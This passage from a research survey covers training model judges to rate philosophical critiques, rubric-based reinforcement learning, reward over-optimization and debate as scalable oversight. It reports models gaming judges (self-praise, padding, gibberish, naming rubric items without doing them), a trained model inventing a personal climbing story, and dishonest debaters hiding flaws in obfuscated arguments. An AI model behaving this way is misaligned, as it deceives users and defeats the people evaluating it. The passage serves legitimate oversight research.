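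A judge could achieve the last result by rating everything lower, but that wouldn't improve its ranking error, which depends only on the order of the ratings. So the judge must have learned something about which critiques are better. It might still have learned to rate model-written text lower in general, which would improve the order whenever a weak model-written critique is compared with a good human one. Measuring the error only on pairs of model-written critiques would help rule this out, but the post doesn't report that figure.

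### Paraphrases and translations

The trained judge still outperformed the original Qwen on paraphrased critiques, so it hadn't merely memorized phrases. However, Qwen's ratings depended little on exact wording even before training, when it gave a critique and its paraphrase almost the same rating.

Translation into Mandarin was a harder test, and the trained judge did worse on two of the five splits. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early. On split 4, the improvement in Mandarin was about 40% as large as in English after three epochs and about 75% as large after twelve. But the Mandarin ratings on split 4 had improved even with the shorter training, so it is still unknown whether longer training would fix the two splits where the judge did worse.

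Many cues survive both paraphrase and translation. In LMCA, the team's own long critiques are almost always strong, and a long critique is still fairly long in Mandarin. A translated critique also keeps its examples and still names the particular claim it attacks. A judge that had learned to reward length and detail could therefore pass both tests without following the arguments.

If a model learns a shortcut that works throughout a dataset, testing it on unseen critiques from that dataset won't expose the shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives an example from another task, finding the step in a record where something went wrong. After fine-tuning with LoRA, two Qwen models found the step in at least 310 of 311 records that they had not seen in training. On records altered for a test called "Task continued", the smaller model's accuracy fell to 2.3% and 0.6% in two training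 runs, and the larger model's to 64.0% and 68.8%. Before fine-tuning, the same alteration had lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, so fine-tuning had made it more accurate on the original records but less robust to this alteration.

A more informative test of a conceptual judge than paraphrasing would be to change the argument while keeping nearly all the words. The change from "second premise" to "first premise", suggested earlier for training a critic, would work here too. If the judge's ratings depend on the argument, its rating of the strong Aunt Dahlia reply should fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The researchers didn't run a test like this.

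### Prompting a strong model instead

Someone who needs only a few hundred ratings may not need to train a model. If an LMCA position already has three rated critiques, for example, Cooper and colleagues give a strong model the rubric and those critiques with their ratings, then ask it to rate a fourth. They call the results "fairly accurate" but give no figure. The examples presumably help by showing how demanding the expert is about that position. On a different scoring task, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) also found that rated examples brought a model judge closer to the reference scores, and that eight examples worked best.

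A new position has no rated critiques, so an expert would have to rate some. Rating three takes about half an hour, which is manageable for ten positions but adds up to 500 hours for a thousand. The strong model's reasoning also costs money. When Dhoot and colleagues had models rate LMCA critiques, most of Qwen3.8-27B's answers exceeded 1,024 tokens, so they raised the limit to 4,096. The fine-tuned judge answers in one token and needs no examples.

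Prompting works better for small evaluations, or when improved models come out every few months and developers don't want to fine-tune each one. Fine-tuning makes more sense for reinforcement learning, which can require hundreds of thousands of ratings.

### Combining several judges

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten model judges score each answer for different qualities, such as truthfulness, clarity or logical consistency, with one quality per judge. They then trained a small neural network to predict an overall score from the ten. It explained 58% of the variation in the overall scores, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges and 35% for the best single judge. The network was also more robust when the researchers distorted the judges' scores. But the overall scores came from a language model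 playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO, so the study shows little about agreement with experts.

LMCA would suit this method because each of its dimensions could have its own judge, but a simple average of the judges' scores would work badly. The weak Aunt Dahlia reply has perfect scores on four of the six separate dimensions, counting the absence of dead weight as 1, so its average is 0.67, while the experts' overall ratings are about 0. A learned combination would have to give no credit for centrality without strength. The neural network could represent this. Sprejer and colleagues' other method, which adds up a separate curve for each judge, could not easily do so, although it did almost as well on their data.

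Combining the judges' verdicts cannot correct a mistake that all the judges make. Letting them discuss their verdicts may not help either. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Really Judge?* that models in a debate tend to converge on the majority view, which adds noise to their judgements. A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. Their disagreements can also show which critiques an expert should look at, as they did in the making of LMCA.

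### Judges that reason first

The single-digit judge cannot work through a difficult argument before rating it, which could limit how much it can learn. *JudgeLRM* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning improved judges less in categories where more of the questions required reasoning. The comparison covered only five categories, and fine-tuning still helped a great deal in the LMCA experiment. But reasoning considerably improved Opus 4.8's ratings, so a trained judge might do better if it also reasoned.

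Researchers have found ways to train such judges without expert reasoning to imitate. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, a model writes a plan for evaluating an answer, carries it out and gives a verdict, then trains on plans and evaluations it generated itself. *J1* uses reinforcement learning and turns every judging task into one where a program can check the verdict. Its 32-billion-parameter judge trained only on synthetic data and beat OpenAI's o3 on some benchmarks.

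The same approach could work for LMCA. A program can measure how close a judge's rating of an objection to utilitarianism is to the expert's rating, even though nobody can check whether utilitarianism is true. The expert's rating would replace the missing $y^*$, at least for training the judge.

However, this reward would sometimes go to bad reasoning. A judge that rated the weak Aunt Dahlia reply low because it is short would get the same reward as one that had found the mistake. To address this, a developer could use the method in *EnGRICH* (2026), which splits a judge's written critique into separate claims, and match those claims against the reasons that people gave. This would require LMCA's raters to write down many more of their reasons.

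A reasoning judge is worth the extra computation when arguments take several steps to check, or when a person will want to check the reasons for a verdict. Its verdicts may still be inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the 7-billion-parameter *JudgeLRM* judge was only 14% less inconsistent than the model it started from, while M-Prometheus, a fine-tuned judge of the same size, was 50% less inconsistent. The single-digit judge at least gives the same rating each time it reads the same text.

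### From judge to reward

The researchers behind the Qwen judge had not yet used it to train a model that writes arguments. They call this a natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. As of early October 2026, no one else appears to have published results from trying this with the judge. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page recruiting research fellows, says that fellows will test whether training ideas improve conceptual reasoning, but it reports no results.

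*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which a model trained on moral argumentation with itself as the judge. Before training, a separate 31-billion-parameter judge found that 54.3% of the model's replies accepted the framing of the post they were answering, while the model found this in only 5.2%. The outside judge also flagged 97.2% of the cases that the model flagged, so the two differed mainly in strictness. The verdicts alone don't show which level of strictness is right. Expert ratings could provide a standard, but a judge would have to match the actual values of the ratings, and the ranking error measures only whether it puts critiques in the right order.

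## Reinforcement learning with rubrics and model judges

No one has yet published results from using an LMCA judge as a reward, so the best evidence comes from other subjects. Since 2025, several teams have used judge models' scores as rewards in medicine, science, everyday requests and creative writing, and most of them give the judge a rubric.

### From a rubric to a training signal

A typical round of training has five steps:

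1. A person or a strong language model writes a rubric for each question.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the same question.
3. A judge model checks each answer against the rubric, and a program turns the verdicts into a score.
4. The program compares each score with the average for that group of answers.
5. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round.

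Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, score an answer by the share of the available points it earns:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The comparison within the group uses a quantity called the *advantage*. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, give the usual formula for a group of $G$ answers:

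$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

To see how this works in philosophy, take the LMCA position that poverty does not make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a well-known argument against such claims. If someone boards a train without being able to pay, the staff will remove her, so other people are stopping her from travelling. Suppose that a language model turns Cohen's argument into this rubric:

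| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the difference between freedom and ability accurately | 1 |
| Uses the example of a passenger whom staff remove from a train because she can't pay | 4 |
| Explains that other people stop the passenger from travelling | 4 |
| Considers a reply that a defender of the position could make | 1 |

The model in training then writes four answers, each of which states the difference between freedom and ability accurately:

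| What else the answer does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys both views and mentions a reply, but gives no argument | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| Gives the train example and explains what it shows | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| Gives the train example, concludes only that poverty is unpleasant, and mentions a reply | 0.6 | +0.47 |
| Imagines a country that charges a million dollars for permission to leave, and argues that most people there aren't free to go | 0.1 | −1.09 |

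The exit fee makes Cohen's point about as well as the train does, but training would discourage it even more than the empty survey. The rubric causes this by naming one example instead of describing what any example has to do. Suppose the two heavily weighted criteria were "gives a case in which somebody stops a person only because she can't pay" and "explains why the case counts against the position". The exit-fee answer would then score 0.9 and have an advantage of +0.87. The answer that draws the wrong lesson from the train would still score 0.6, but its advantage would fall to −0.17 because the rest of the group had improved.

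Dividing by the spread of the scores can turn a tiny difference into a large advantage. If four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last one has an advantage of +1.73, which is more than the excellent answer got in the table. A judge that gives fractional ratings will often produce such small gaps by accident, and training will reinforce them as if they were real differences. The advantage also applies to every word of an answer, so a bad sentence in a good essay becomes more likely along with the rest.

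Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to adding up points at all, because very different answers can earn the same total. They borrow a method for scoring exams, in which each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. In the standard version, an answer of quality $\theta$ meets the criterion with probability

$$P(c_j=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

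A criterion that good and bad answers meet about equally often has low discrimination, so it hardly affects the estimate of quality. Stating the difference between freedom and ability might be such a criterion, since even the empty survey includes it. Yazdani and colleagues train a network to predict both numbers from the text of the question and the criterion. Their method assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality. That would be a problem in philosophy, where an essay can be excellent because it rejects the question's assumptions, and so meet almost none of the criteria.

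### Medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same with science questions. Language models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, and its rubric gives the most weight to the correct formula and a safe dose. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged them.

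In a separate comparison, they trained models on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| How the model was trained | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates it with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
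| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The 32.0% score is the most encouraging result for philosophy, because it beat a plain rating by 8 points without anyone supplying the correct answer. A reference answer without a rubric helped about as much, though, and using both worked best. A philosophy expert could supply good arguments in place of a reference answer, but the rubric would then omit whatever the expert had overlooked, as the train rubric did.

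Some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that appeal to a model judge. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers. The best rubric method beat a plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions are multiple-choice and appealing to a judge can't raise the score.

Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating worked better than adding up the points. Such a judge might give the exit-fee argument some credit even under the narrow rubric. Using one list of general criteria, such as conciseness, for every question did worse because it missed what each question required. LMCA also uses the same dimensions for every critique, but centrality and strength depend on the position being critiqued, so they're much more specific than conciseness.

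Only 377 of the 20,166 medical questions concern ethics, so the results are weak evidence about moral reasoning. A rubric can also penalize a model for pointing out a mistake in the question. One science question asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility, and its rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A model that said there is no such thing could lose those points. This doesn't matter much in chemistry, but the best response to a question in philosophy is often to show that it rests on a confusion.

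Later work in science uses the rubric for more than scoring. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) identifies which abilities the criteria test and concentrates on the ones the model lacks, which raised scores on scientific questions by up to 7.43 over the original model. Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, derived rubrics from about 100,000 technical documents and gave the judge background material hidden from the model in training. In philosophy, that material could be expert-rated critiques of the same position. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics in mathematics that penalize spurious steps that checking only the final answer would miss. This is closer to what philosophy needs, since a bad argument can also reach a true conclusion about free will.

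### Everyday requests and creative writing

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) created checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. Small models first produced answers of varying quality to each request. A larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into yes-or-no questions. A judge scored answers on each question, with help from programs where possible. The researchers then paired answers and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one, instead of using group-relative training.

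On FollowBench, a test of following instructions, the share of requests on which the model satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Checklists written from the request alone, without looking at bad answers, raised it only to 72.8%. Using bad answers to write rubrics might also suit philosophy, because LMCA contains hundreds of weak critiques that could show what tends to go wrong. But most of these requests are unlike philosophy, because you can usually tell whether an answer did what the user asked.

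A low ranking error on LMCA wouldn't guarantee that a judge works well as a reward, as the comparison with Skywork, a leading reward model, suggests. On a hard set of conversations, Skywork predicted the better answer 89.9% of the time, against 80.7% for the checklists. Yet training with Skywork lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5%. On AlpacaEval, Skywork produced the better model, with a win rate of 44.8% against 36.2% for the checklists, so which reward is better depends on what one wants the model to learn.

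Jia and colleagues found much the same in Chinese creative writing. They compared a conventional reward model, which gives each text a single score, with a judge that writes out principles and a critique before comparing two texts. The judge matched human preferences on only 57.5% of pairs, against 64.7% for the reward model, but the model trained with the judge wrote better by the researchers' own measure.

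For each prompt, the method picks one of the model's answers at random and has the judge compare each of the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. If the random answer is so good or so bad that nearly all the results are the same, the method discards the prompt because it provides little training signal. A developer could train a similar judge for philosophy on pairs of LMCA critiques.

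In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on just over 5,000 examples. The model's average score on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions rose from 65.29 to 70.50. They call these tests "humanities-centric", but their rubrics for open-ended answers mostly reward voice, empathy and style rather than philosophical reasoning.

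Training with rubrics can lead a model to invent experiences. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the original model was asked when in its life it had felt most alive, and it replied that it doesn't have such moments. The trained model made up a story about climbing alone in the Swiss Alps. Huang and colleagues present the story as an example of more human writing, and one of their style rubrics rewards authentic-sounding prose with sensory details. Philosophers often argue from what seems true to them on reflection, so a model that had learned to invent experiences might also invent intuitions.

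Rubrics for different goals can also conflict. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about 6 points each, while training only on instruction following lowered one emotional-intelligence score by 2.2. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the model on instruction following first and creativity afterwards. Even so, the final model's score fell from 63.00 to 60.35 on GPQA-Diamond and from 63.77 to 59.43 on programming.

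Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a model that compares pairs of its own answers using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and objectivity. To keep the model's judgements accurate, the developers also update it as a judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics. This assumes that better judgement on those tasks carries over to open-ended questions, which is as uncertain for judging answers as it is for writing them.

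As of early October 2026, the closest work to rubric training for argumentative essays seems to be on long research reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a rubric for a report on network failures that penalizes merely listing them. A similar penalty for merely listing objections would help in philosophy, but the comparison is limited because explaining why a network fails is mostly a matter of fact.

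### When the reward rises and quality falls

A judge that is right about most answers can still be a poor target for training, because training pushes the model toward answers the judge overrates. At first, real quality and the measured reward usually rise together. If training continues long enough, real quality can fall while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model play the part of the human raters, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality roughly followed

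$$Q(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the model $\pi$ from its starting point. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimization sets in.

Quality peaks where the slope $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$ is zero, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5, where the gain is about 1.8. By a distance of 8, the model has lost a quarter of that gain. At about 12.2 it is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.3 would move the peak to 10.3 and raise the gain there to 3.1, so even a modest improvement in the judge could allow a much larger gain.

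The usual penalty for moving away from the original model didn't solve the problem. In these experiments, it did no better than stopping training early. To stop at the right time, a developer has to know the true quality of the model's answers, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton could measure only because they used a model in place of humans.

More recent work shows the same danger with newer models and harder-to-check answers. Jia and colleagues trained one model with the conventional reward model and another with the pairwise judge:

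| | Conventional reward model | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Score on WritingBench, a public test | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Score on the researchers' own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Average length of a response | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Part spent explaining or praising the response | 417 | 58 |

The first model had the highest WritingBench score in the study, even though some of its responses had turned into gibberish. The score on the researchers' own test isn't a neutral measure, because it came from another reward model that they had trained on human preferences for the same prompts, but anybody can recognize gibberish without that score.

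Aggarwal and colleagues found that small differences in a judge's accuracy can have large effects on training, even when every question has a known answer. They trained the same model on the Principia problems with different judges deciding whether its answers were equivalent to the correct ones. On a set of difficult cases, one judge agreed with people 82.74% of the time and another 95.24%. Training with the stronger judge raised the model's average score from 13.31 to 31.80, while training with the weaker one lowered it to 9.54. The weaker judge erred less often in ordinary use than on the difficult cases, and a philosophy judge's mistakes might be harder to exploit. But the experts who rated LMCA sometimes disagree a good deal, so a philosophy judge with 95% agreement seems a long way off.

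A score can fall during training for reasons other than over-optimization. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on rubrics for complex instructions. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. Because the score was the reward being optimized, its decline suggests unstable training rather than a model that had learned to fool the judge. Developers can detect this kind of failure by plotting the reward.

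### What it looks like in an essay

A model trained with a flawed judge would probably write philosophy essays that are too long, because each extra paragraph is another chance to satisfy a criterion. But in the *Autorubric* experiment, responses to validation prompts became 33% shorter while their scores improved.

Praise is another symptom. In the model trained with the conventional reward model, explanation or praise of the response itself made up more than a fifth of the average response. Huang and colleagues also found that praise, including praise of the user's question, was a common trick. Calling the problem of free will fascinating at the start of an essay, or calling the essay's own discussion balanced at the end, tells the reader nothing about free will.

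Hedging is harder to deal with because philosophers have good reasons to be uncertain. If a rubric gives a point for considering a reply, a model can earn it just by writing that "critics may disagree". But penalising hedges can reward unwarranted confidence. The developers of Kimi K2 discouraged disclaimers and statements of self-doubt, and acknowledge that their rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. A better rubric would reward an essay for identifying which premise is doubtful and explaining how the conclusion would change if that premise were false.

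The most serious problem is that an essay can mention everything on the rubric without doing any of it. Viswanathan and colleagues saw an early form of this. Their models trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) advises against rubrics consisting only of items like "the response mentions A". *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, has two principles that carry over well to philosophy: "Require mechanism, not observation" and "Test action, not acknowledgment". By these principles, the train rubric would give no credit for naming the passenger unless the essay explained why her removal matters.

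*MetaRubric* (2026) has instructions for a more mechanical check, which uses multiple-choice questions that somebody could answer after reading a good response, but not from the question alone. For the essay on poverty, one question could be who or what stops the passenger from travelling. Someone who had read only the essay that concluded that poverty is unpleasant, and nothing more, would have to guess. The check would show whether the essay conveyed the argument, but not whether the argument was good.

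### Wei Dai's objection and the available defences

People can easily spot all of these exploits, which suggests that expert judges would fix the problem, but Wei Dai doubts that human evaluations can withstand a superhuman optimizer.

A rough calculation shows why his worry is reasonable. Suppose that a judge gives top marks to a worthless argument once in every 10,000 answers. A test on all 1,461 LMCA critiques would have about an 86% chance of containing no such mistake. But a training run with 20,000 questions and 16 answers to each would contain about 32 such mistakes. Each of those worthless arguments would receive a high advantage, so the model would become more likely to write similar ones. The same reasoning applies to any judge with blind spots, whether a person or a model.

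The objection is strongest for a superhuman optimizer, though, and the models in these experiments were far from superhuman. It doesn't show that a short period of training against good judges would make a model worse. The curve of Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggests that it would make the model better, since quality usually improves at first. Whether training is safe therefore depends on whether developers can tell when to stop, and on how many of the judge's mistakes they can remove beforehand.

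Huang and colleagues removed some mistakes by looking for answers with suspiciously high rewards and writing a new rubric against the tricks they found. An answer that praised the question or itself received zero, whatever its other merits. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed much longer training. They also limited how much an answer could gain from excelling at a single criterion. These measures work on tricks that somebody has noticed, but a false premise that most readers accept wouldn't look suspicious.

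*AMARIS* (2026) extends this approach by having a language model revise the rubric during training. Some criteria, such as correctness, never change, while others can become stricter as the model being trained improves or as new tricks appear. The system also keeps notes for later revisions, for example that a criterion for wit tends to produce sarcasm. Changing the rubric makes it harder for the model to settle on one exploit. But a reviser that can't detect a flaw in an argument won't write a criterion against it, and it could even weaken a good criterion because the model keeps failing it.

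Another defence is to train the judge on answers from the model it will judge. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge to reason about the model's answers to problems with verifiable rewards, then used its comparisons to train the model. Models trained this way did better than those whose judge was only prompted, even when that judge was larger, and better than those whose judge was trained on other models' answers. The advantage extended to following instructions, where there was no correct answer to check. In philosophy, expert ratings of the model's latest arguments could replace verifiable rewards. LMCA alone wouldn't be enough, because a model in training will soon write critiques unlike any in the dataset.

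Fresh ratings would also help developers decide when to stop training. Rating 100 new arguments at each of ten points during training, at ten minutes per argument, would take experts about 167 hours. If the judge's scores kept rising while the experts' scores did not, training would have gone too far. The experts should not know which version of the model wrote each argument, and their ratings should not become part of the reward, or the model would start to exploit those too. Even with these precautions, developers would mistake arguments that fooled both the judge and the experts for progress.

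## Debate between models: rules and guarantees

Model judges have blind spots, and a model trained against a fixed judge tends to find them. Debate gives a second model an incentive to point them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

### The game

A round of training has five steps:

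1. Two models, here called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the debate and picks a winner. The judge's instructions could be to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

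Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model, so each always faces an opponent of its own strength. This kind of training, called self-play, produced the programs that beat the best human players at Go. A judge model trained on people's verdicts can decide most of the debates in their place. After training, users can ask for an answer without a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Unlike contestants in a school debate, Alice and Bob choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a false answer. A debater can lose because of a single refuted statement, even if its other statements were good.

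Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether it is wrong to create a life that will be barely worth living, if this affects nobody else and the alternative is to create nobody. Alice says it isn't wrong, because the life will contain more good than bad and so being created doesn't harm the child. Bob says it is wrong, because the child will suffer a great deal and larger benefits don't always excuse a harm. In a case adapted from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, a rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm to save her life, but not to give her a bar of gold, even if the gold is worth more to her than an unbroken arm.

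Alice accepts this but replies that the woman would have been fine if the rescuer had left her alone, whereas the child would never have existed. Bob answers that the child's suffering will be just as real. They now disagree only about whether it is permissible to impose suffering, for the sake of greater benefits, on someone who can't consent and would not otherwise exist. The judge has to decide that question.

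The debaters never discussed whether a huge number of such lives would be better than a few excellent ones, although philosophers have written a lot about it. The full case for an answer is a tree containing every statement and every possible reply, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is informative, because Bob attacks wherever he thinks Alice is weakest. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

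### How much a weak judge can decide

To find out how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple program $H$. It has to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, $H$ can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model proposes a solution and $H$ checks it, $H$ can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In a debate, Alice wins with perfect play if she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement that works, and so on until $H$ approves:

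$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

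Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch the mistake by checking about 20 sums and testing one number, without counting all the primes below a million.

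The result has several assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, so he must be able to count the primes himself.
- The judge never makes a mistake about the final claim.
- The answer to the question follows from claims that the judge can check.
- Training finds perfect play. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees this. They worry, for example, that both debaters might become honest and forget how to refute lies, after which one could start lying again and win.

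They call the result an analogy, and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can go wrong when debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano held debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

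Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of a hundred steps. The argument needs every step, and exactly one of them is false. Bob has good independent evidence against the conclusion, so he knows there is a mistake, but neither he nor Alice knows where it is. He can say only that each step is 99% likely to be true, while Alice says each is certain. If the judge examines a random step, Alice will be right 99 times out of 100. After examining 50 steps, the judge has only a 50% chance of having found the mistake.

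The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob, because a dishonest Bob could insist that a correct argument contains a mistake somewhere and that he doesn't know where. If Alice wins whenever the judge finds no mistake, she can usually win with a false conclusion, but if she loses whenever Bob claims there is a hidden mistake, no long argument can succeed, however good it is.

Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. Quick tests show that a certain 617-digit number, RSA-2048, is not prime, but finding its factors is far too hard. Alice can claim that it has no prime factor below some number $X$, and none above $X$ either. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably tell which, because if he could, he could factor the number.

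They also give a general recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the answer follows easily.

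The judge can therefore trust limited debaters' arguments only if they are short enough to check thoroughly, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't matter. Cooper and colleagues expect obfuscation to be at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, and included clarity in the LMCA ratings partly for this reason. Rating clarity should catch vague statements, but a long argument can still contain a mistake that nobody notices, even if each statement is clear.

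Some tricks are easier to prevent, such as using "harm" in one sense early in a debate and another sense later, depending on which is more convenient. Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, and because the copy hasn't processed the rest of the debate, it can't tailor its answer to what came later. This method suits AI models much better than people, and it could be especially useful in philosophy, since differences of interpretation caused most of the problems among the LMCA raters.

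### Changing the rules

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward, even with limited computing power. To get this guarantee, the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. If Alice's argument has a hundred steps and one is false, Bob can read them all, find the false one and show it to the judge, who has to examine only that step. But if each step rests on a hundred smaller ones, Alice has to write out 10,000, and another layer would make it a million. Writing out every step is realistic for a journal article that depends on a few premises, but probably not for a complete defence of utilitarianism.

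*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that nobody has to write everything out. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, her reward grows with the size of Bob's error. The debate then continues on that subclaim. The rules measure Bob's error against a human judgement in the last round, and against what his next set of estimates implies in earlier rounds.

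Bob can now deal with the hundred-step argument by giving every step a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she will almost certainly pick a true step. Bob's estimate for that step is wrong by only one percentage point, so she earns almost nothing.

Bob can use the same estimates against a correct argument. Suppose all hundred steps are true, but Bob claims that exactly one is false and is equally likely to be any of them. He again gives each step a 99% chance of being true, although his claim implies that the argument certainly fails. Alice can expose an error of only one percentage point in his estimate for any step, so she has little to gain by telling the truth.

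An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of changing from true to false or the reverse,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

For the hundred-step argument, $\rho$ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail. Suppose instead that Alice claims that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn this, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those that favour the drug. Bob's estimates for those studies would have to be off by 25 percentage points on average, so $\rho$ is 4, and Alice could easily expose errors that large.

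An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a stable argument and knows whether its subclaims are true. An honest Bob can win on average against false claims, even if the argument is unstable. When an argument is unstable, the rules therefore tend to make the safer mistake of rejecting a true conclusion rather than accepting a false one.

These guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on Bob's work also grows in proportion to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round. For a hundred subclaims that factor is about $10^{90}$, so Alice has to break her argument into a few parts at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it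 defined stability. They corrected it in the July 2026 version.

### Theory from 2026

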